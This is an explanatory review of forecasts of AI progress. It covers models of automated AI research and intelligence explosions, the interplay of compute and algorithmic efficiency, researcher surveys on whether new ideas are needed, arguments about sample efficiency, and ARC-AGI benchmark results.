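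This is a reasonable way to represent better ideas, because a company with better taste learns more from the same chips. But nobody has much data on how taste improves with effective compute. The model's dates also depend heavily on how hard it is to lengthen the coding tasks that AI can do. If each doubling of task length takes the same increase in effective compute, a fully automated coder doesn't arrive until 2042 in the model.

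METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not separate research taste from coding. It therefore forecasts when AI will take over AI research, but not how much superhuman taste would speed up progress. METR concludes that the AI Futures results are fairly robust to simplification. Because the two models share many assumptions, their agreement is not independent evidence for the date.

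In METR's version, a higher β and slower automation delay the result most. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, METR expects software efficiency to rise by a factor of between 10^3 and 10^8 by 2035. Over nine years, that is a factor of 2.2 to 7.7 per year, about the same range as the estimates from released models. METR says the two main uncertainties are the measurement of algorithmic progress and how much real work AI can automate with a given amount of effective compute.

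### What happens when compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues made a much simpler assumption, which is that experiment compute is the only research input. In their model, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, its time horizon, grows as follows:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (growth rate of training compute + growth rate of algorithmic efficiency)

Their comparison of Llama and Qwen models gives a γ of about 0.454. The law of motion implies that algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute both grow at rate g, the time horizon grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × g, so halving g halves the horizon's growth rate.

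Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With that value, ten times as much compute of both kinds makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer directly, and 7.7 times longer in total once the extra experiments have produced better algorithms. A forecaster who assumed that algorithmic progress would continue at its old rate would therefore badly underestimate the effect of a slowdown in compute.

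In OpenAI's own spending forecast, as reported in 2025, compute growth slows after about 2028. Under that forecast, the model projects that AI systems will first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown.

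Whitfill and colleagues also tried including human researchers as an input. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so including them makes little difference if people do the research. Allowing for the weaker gains from compute in their largest models matters more, lengthening the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

These dates are more useful as an illustration than as a forecast. The argument requires time horizons and compute to have grown at constant rates, but Tadepalli reports that METR's newer tests show time horizons doubling every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The model also assumes that no amount of AI labour can speed up research. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the model provides no evidence against one.

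### When better algorithms need larger training runs

Economists often measure technology as whatever growth the other inputs fail to explain. Applied to AI, this gives:

C = A × T

C is capability, T is training compute, and A is C/T. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this formula is wrong if algorithms improve more at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Part of the measured rise in A would then have come from the growth of T. They offer an extreme alternative:

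C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers, so better algorithms help only if the training run is large enough to use them. Suppose A and T both start at 100, in arbitrary units:

| Change | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A rises tenfold, T stays fixed | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| T rises tenfold, A stays fixed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Both rise tenfold | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

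A tenfold improvement in algorithms makes capability ten times greater under the usual formula, but under the alternative it adds nothing until T grows, because capability can't exceed T², or 10,000. Automated researchers could therefore invent far better methods but have no training run large enough to benefit from them.

The last row shows why historical data can't easily distinguish between the two formulas. When algorithms and compute rise together, as they have, the formulas can give exactly the same results. They differ only when one input stops growing.

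Gundlach's results extrapolate far from small runs, so Cunningham and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the results show "conclusively" that the usual formula is wrong. Forethought calculated from the same research that a developer with fixed compute would still have gained a factor of 155 in eight years, so the extreme alternative, in which developers gain nothing without more compute, isn't accurate either.

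They also suggest that past progress could be a misleading guide. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their companies kept building larger ones. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as some academic groups do now. Economists call this directed technical change. A software intelligence explosion might still be possible in that case, even if past progress depended on scale.

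### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For acceleration to sustain itself, the product of three numbers has to exceed 1:

- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research input, which is about 1 if both triple every year
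- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index
- the number of index points gained when the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by one, which is about 6.5

Each index point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey. Its models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, so the reported gain comes to roughly 9% a point, and even that is probably an overestimate. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback is not yet strong enough but seems to be getting stronger.

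This conclusion depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the first number becomes ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. The required gain then falls to about 7% per point, less than the 9% from the survey. The figure of 6.5 is also uncertain, because it is based on the effect of training compute, and better algorithms may not have the same effect.

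Even if the condition holds for a while, the acceleration could stop. AI may improve some parts of training much faster than others, and some parts, such as making code use its chips fully, can improve only a little. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

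### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, objects to models that add up all research labour into one total. Such models imply that enough first-year students could do better AI research than one of the field's leading scientists. His model instead divides AI research into tasks that are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. In this model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

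If AI can do half of the research tasks with unlimited efficiency, people still have to do the rest, and total research can rise to only about 6 times what the human staff could produce alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Efficiency gains therefore can't sustain an explosion unless AI also becomes able to do more of the tasks.

Capability without growing efficiency can't either, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. If a company's chips supply as much labour as its staff, automating more tasks can at most double its research. Tadepalli's conditions for an explosion are:

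growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input > 1

rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research input) > 1

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and all the rates are logarithmic. In his central estimates, efficiency grows at 0.92 a year (a factor of 2.5) and research staff at 0.86 a year (a factor of 2.4). The first ratio is therefore 1.07, which is barely enough.

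He estimated the human-only share from time horizons. In METR's collection of 96 tasks, each doubling of the time horizon would put about 60% of the remaining work within AI's reach. After removing compute's contribution to the growth in time horizons, he got a second ratio of 3.45. The estimate assumes that METR's tasks have roughly the same spread of lengths as AI research, which nobody has shown.

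Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published estimates. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. He warned against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak and mostly describe the past.

Whether an explosion occurs in the model depends mainly on how fast efficiency improves. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model combines four estimates of the rate, which range from about 9% a year, for the part of past progress that doesn't depend on scale, to 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after adjusting for cheaper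 hardware.

The model leaves out experiment compute. Tadepalli calls this a critical limitation, and it could change the answer. Whitfill and colleagues' version with human researchers gives labour a weight of about 0.67 and experiment compute the rest. If experiment compute grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's supply of chips did, research input grew by about 0.97 a year and the efficiency ratio is 0.95. If experiment compute then stays fixed while AI labour grows, only the labour part of research increases, and the ratio falls to 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64, which is well below 1.

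The model also leaves out full automation and AI with better research taste than any person, both of which would make an explosion more likely.

### Counting the missing ideas

None of these models includes the possibility that some ability necessary for advanced AI requires a new idea, however much effective compute a developer has. They do include past ideas indirectly, because forecasters use measured rates of algorithmic progress that cover the years when transformers replaced LSTMs. Extending those rates assumes that research will occasionally produce something as valuable.

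Forecasters do this because they can count staff, chips and spending every year, but they can't count undiscovered ideas or tell how much research each will take.

The Median Group, a small research organisation, tried to model ideas directly. Its insight-based model uses a list of past AI discoveries to estimate how many remain. A simple calculation of this kind might assume a 1/x chance that advanced AI requires more than x times as many ideas as researchers have found so far. This gives an even chance that they already have at least half the ideas they need. If AI research has produced ideas at a steady pace for 70 years and continues to do so, the median wait for the rest is another 70 years, and the chance of finding them all within ten years is 12.5%.

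The result depends heavily on the assumed pace of discovery. If ideas arrive in proportion to research effort, and effort has always grown by 20% a year, cumulative effort doubles every 3.8 years. The median wait is then 3.8 years instead of 70, with the same list of discoveries. The list also depends on judgements about whether the transformer counts as one idea or several, and whether it counts for more than a better activation function.

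Davidson's earlier work on "semi-informative priors" does not use a list. It treats each year of AI research so far as a failed attempt to produce general AI, and lowers the chance of success a little after each failure. If the chance was 1/m in the first year, it is 1/(m + n) after n failures. After 70 years of failure, the chance of success within the next ten years is 2.6% with m = 300 and 5.6% with m = 100. Counting attempts in units of research effort or compute instead of years gives higher chances when those inputs are growing quickly.

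This approach avoids the mistake of assuming that known methods will work. But it ignores how much AI systems can already do, so it makes sense only as a starting point to combine with other evidence.

### How missing ideas could change the date

A forecast that leaves out new ideas can put advanced AI too late or too early. Suppose advanced AI needs a million times more effective compute than developers have, and effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 each year. The gap would close in 5.8 years, or in 2.9 years if somebody immediately found a method that cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 1,000.

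If advanced AI also needs an idea that more compute can't replace, and researchers have a 5% chance of finding it each year, the median wait is 13.5 years. Developers would then probably have enough effective compute long before they knew how to use it.

AI agents that do research could shorten the wait. If they raised the yearly chance from 5% to 20%, the median wait would fall to about three years. That depends on whether agents become good at open-ended research, and the ones Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly at it. Cunningham and colleagues think agents may speed up measurable improvements while remaining poor at major breakthroughs. They also suggest that a system built only to improve benchmark scores might happen to discover one of the missing abilities, such as learning from very few examples while in use.

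## What AI researchers say about the need for new ideas

In two recent surveys of AI researchers, most respondents doubted that current methods would be enough to reach advanced AI, though the surveys differed in their questions and respondents.

### Surveys about current methods

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that matches people at most intellectual work. About 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

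The survey had 475 respondents. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots, so the 76% figure may be based on considerably fewer than 475 people.

The wording does not specify what counts as a current approach. Someone who expected better data and many small improvements to be enough could still say that scaling alone is unlikely to work. The 76% figure therefore does not measure how many think a fundamental idea is missing.

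The publication Cybernews asked about that more directly, in a survey of 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, gives these answers:

| What AGI requires | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% |

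Even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so this result doesn't establish that most researchers expect to need a breakthrough. The difference from AAAI's 76% doesn't show that opinion has shifted, because both the question and the sample changed.

Some researchers who thought a breakthrough was necessary still expected AGI soon or thought it already existed. Of the 103, about 68 said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years: 23 said it exists now, 25 expected it within two years, and 20 expected it in three to five years. About 54 said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 people were in both groups, and they must expect the breakthrough within five years or believe that it has already happened.

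### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times since 2016 about when advanced AI might arrive. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the latest survey took place in December 2024, and the results were published in September 2026. AI Impacts e-mailed invitations to 19,874 addresses taken from papers at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses.

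In the 2016 survey, respondents estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098.

The two milestones differ, but a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. The 56-year gap between them suggests that many respondents don't have a settled forecast. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers can't fully explain the gap.

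*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys and warns that optimists about AI may be over-represented. Experts disagree widely even on narrower questions. In a 2025 survey cited in the review, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematics problems) by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%.

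Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed that AI threatens human existence. That criticism applies less to the questions about dates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that critics have underestimated how robust the method is. In 2023 her team found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who know most about unpublished methods, because those companies now publish less.

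AI Impacts has also asked how much less progress AI would have made with half the hardware gains, half the algorithmic progress, half the data or half the researchers. This question bears more directly on the dispute over compute and ideas than asking for a date does, but it is very hard to answer. If the price of compute fell 100-fold, half the gain could mean a 50-fold fall or, counting in orders of magnitude, a tenfold one. The inputs also affect each other, since fewer researchers would have found fewer algorithms. The answers depend on intuition because nobody has seen AI develop under these conditions, whereas in a training experiment researchers can change one input and measure the result.

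It is hard to judge whether researchers' opinions were right, even in hindsight. McCarthy reported in 2007 that most of the field thought new fundamental ideas were necessary. Deep learning then transformed AI, which could support their view. But many of its basic techniques were decades old, and faster chips and larger data sets made them work, so its success could equally be evidence that they were wrong. Surveys are therefore weak evidence of who is right, though they are decent evidence of how much researchers disagree.

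### Claims about what is missing

Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expected another age of research from 2026. He predicted that scaling models up another hundredfold would make a difference but would not transform what they can do.

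His main reason was that models generalise poorly, meaning they do much better on tests than on practical work that differs from their training. He also thought that reinforcement learning teaches models relatively little for the compute it uses. He would not describe the missing idea, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, is working on it. Outsiders therefore can't assess it, and he has a commercial interest in being right. His prediction is still untested, because a hundredfold increase in training compute would take until about mid-2029 if compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year.

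Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, went further at Davos in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he said large language models will never reach humanlike intelligence and that a completely different approach is necessary. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the same event that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. His remark may deserve more weight than most, since his company sells such systems. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed.

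The chapter on robots in AAAI's report gives one argument for a different approach. Text leaves out the everyday knowledge that its readers already share, and a system that only watches videos doesn't learn what its own actions would do. A robot can test cause and effect by acting. But the chapter says that a body is not strictly necessary for this, and a language model that writes code, runs it and reads the error message is also testing cause and effect.

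According to The Decoder, the AAAI panel's other concerns include long-term planning, learning continuously, remembering particular events and understanding causes. Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, emphasises reasoning in IBM's *Beyond big models*. In the AAAI survey, 62% of respondents thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit facts and rules. Reasoning has also improved more than the other abilities since then, largely through further training of neural networks.

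### Learning from far less data

The most detailed recent argument concerns sample efficiency, or how much a learner can do after a given amount of data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 100,000 to a million times as many. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 earlier years as training.

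He thinks developers have made little progress on this and have mainly supplied more and better data. He treats reinforcement learning as another way to make data. The model attempts a problem hundreds or thousands of times, a program picks out the correct attempts, and the model learns from those. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is 63%. That falls to 0.1% if each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, so experts first have to write worked examples.

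As further evidence, Patel notes that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Collecting a model's answers lets competitors copy its training data but not its design. This is suggestive, though published research and staff who change jobs would also help competitors catch up.

Patel disputes the objection that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training for us, arguing that the genome, at about 750 megabytes, is too small to hold the connections of a trained brain. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. He suggests that evolution found good goals and settings for learning, and that most of the learning still happens within a lifetime. Evolution also wouldn't explain why a model that has already learned a dozen programming languages needs so many examples of the next one.

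Another objection is that people also learn from sight and sound. Patel estimates that counting this data would raise a person's total to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap by a factor of 100 or more. He answers that people born blind or deaf get much less of this data but have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

Larger models learn more from each token, but under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, greater size alone does not close the gap. The law treats the errors from limited size and limited data as separate terms, and a larger model reduces only the first. With 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, as in the earlier example, limited size adds 0.16 to the loss and limited data adds 0.25. An infinitely large model would remove the 0.16, so it could reach the same total loss with a data term of 0.41. That would take about 33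 billion tokens, a sixth as many.

The saving in data is slightly larger when developers divide compute between size and data in the best proportion. In that case, the size term is β/α times the data term, where α and β are the law's exponents for size and data. With the published constants, this ratio is 0.84. Removing the size term lets the data term grow by a factor of 1.84, so the data can shrink by a factor of 1.84^(1/β), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. However one counts human experience, the remaining gap is much larger, and he concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

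The calculation is correct, but it measures how well a model predicts the next token, a task at which people are worse than language models. A small fall in loss might come with a large improvement in how quickly a model learns something new. A trained model can already learn a made-up word or rule from one example in its prompt, although it doesn't retain what it learned afterwards. So the formula shows that scale alone won't let developers train on human amounts of text, but not that they need to.

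### Making or buying the data

Patel himself explains why poor sample efficiency may matter less than it seems. A company trains a model once and then runs it in billions of conversations. If it spent a billion dollars teaching a skill that people used a billion times, each use would cost one dollar. No school could afford to give a student hundreds of tutors and millions of exercises to learn how to format a document, but an AI company can. Patel takes these companies' revenue as a sign that the approach is already worth a great deal.

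Training on prepared data works best for tasks that many people do in much the same way. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems that nobody could have prepared training data for. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

Some researchers who build language models think it is a mistake to try to imitate human learning. They accept that the brain shows efficient learning is possible, but say that finding out how it works could cost enormous sums and that existing methods are still improving. They would rather build on what current systems do well by scaling them up and making many small changes to the methods. Anthropic describes most AI progress similarly.

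*From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers how AI could get from human level to far beyond it. The paper expects that developers can increase effective compute and model size by a few more orders of magnitude in the coming years, and suggests that this might be enough if more compute brings more intelligence, as it does in chess programs. Even in chess this has limits, since extra computation helped Stockfish much less in Hippke's tests once the program was already strong. The paper adds that many copies of one model could together run large organisations, even if no copy became more intelligent. It leaves open whether enough of these quantitative gains would produce new kinds of ability.

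If some ability is missing, companies hope that AI systems will help find it. According to Patel, they plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. This is possible in principle, since natural selection was wasteful yet produced brains that learn efficiently, but it needed an enormous number of trials. The plan can also look circular, because research is full of problems with no training data. The weak results that Kirgis and colleagues got from agents on open-ended research give some reason for doubt.

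### A method that would need little compute

Steven Byrnes, whose estimate of past progress was unusually low, expects a different kind of AI to replace language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he predicts that it would not depend on training data for its abilities, and that it would need very little compute to get from an untrained state to AGI if its programmers implemented it efficiently. Researchers could then run many experiments quickly, so he expects a sudden move from the first working version to superintelligence.

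His reasons come largely from the brain. According to the raw figure for Cotra's lifetime anchor, a brain reaches adulthood with far less compute than developers already buy. If a program could learn as well with as little compute, many organisations would already have enough for it. The date of advanced AI would then depend almost entirely on when someone had the idea, and a forecast based on compute would be close to useless.

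But Byrnes has no working system, and evolution supplied the brain's starting point. Some people who agree that an algorithm is missing expect human-like learning to need more compute than present methods, because a system that keeps learning must keep adjusting itself while people use it. So researchers who agree that a fundamental idea is missing can still disagree about whether it would make compute more or less important.

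### The record on ARC-AGI

The computer scientist François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test abilities that scaling might not provide. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Because every puzzle has its own rule, memorised answers should help little.

For years, larger models did little better on the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, although training compute had grown well over tenfold. In December 2024, a preview of o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, scored 76%, and it scored 88% when given 172 times as much computation per puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of the benchmark's public practice set.

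Chollet and his colleagues then released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which the best score in May 2025 was 3.0%. By September 2026 it was 95.0%, though that is OpenAI's own figure. The early low scores therefore didn't prove that neural networks couldn't solve unfamiliar puzzles.

On the first version of the puzzles, new training clearly produced most of the gain. Scaling up the older kind of model had added about five percentage points in four years, and training models to reason then added about seventy. Ho and Berg estimated that such training was worth roughly a tenfold increase in compute on some mathematics and science tests, and it was probably worth far more on these puzzles. Because the model had learned to use extra computation, giving it more per puzzle then halved the remaining failures, from 24% to 12%.

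Outsiders can't divide the later gain on ARC-AGI-2 in the same way, because compute, training methods and data all changed from one model to the next. The capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues gives a very rough guide. Each year, a 3.6-fold increase in training compute adds 0.168 × ln 3.6, or 0.22, to the capability of the best models on this scale, while better methods and data add 0.30. Compute would then account for about 40% of the improvement. But that estimate is an average over many benchmarks and leaves out the compute spent on each answer. A score that rises as quickly as the one on ARC-AGI-2 may also owe more to training on similar puzzles, which a developer can generate in bulk.

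That possibility makes the result weak evidence against Patel's view. A model that finds a rule from three examples is learning efficiently while it solves the puzzle, but it may have needed to train on millions of other puzzles first. The result doesn't refute Sutskever's claim either, because he had already said that models do better on tests than in practice.

The puzzles are also small, each with a single right answer and a rule the solver can forget afterwards. A high score doesn't show whether a model can choose a worthwhile research question, or learn an unfamiliar job over several months and remember it. To test Patel's claim directly, researchers would have to give a model and a person the same limited experience of a new skill, with no specially prepared training data for the model, and compare how well each performs the skill a month later.
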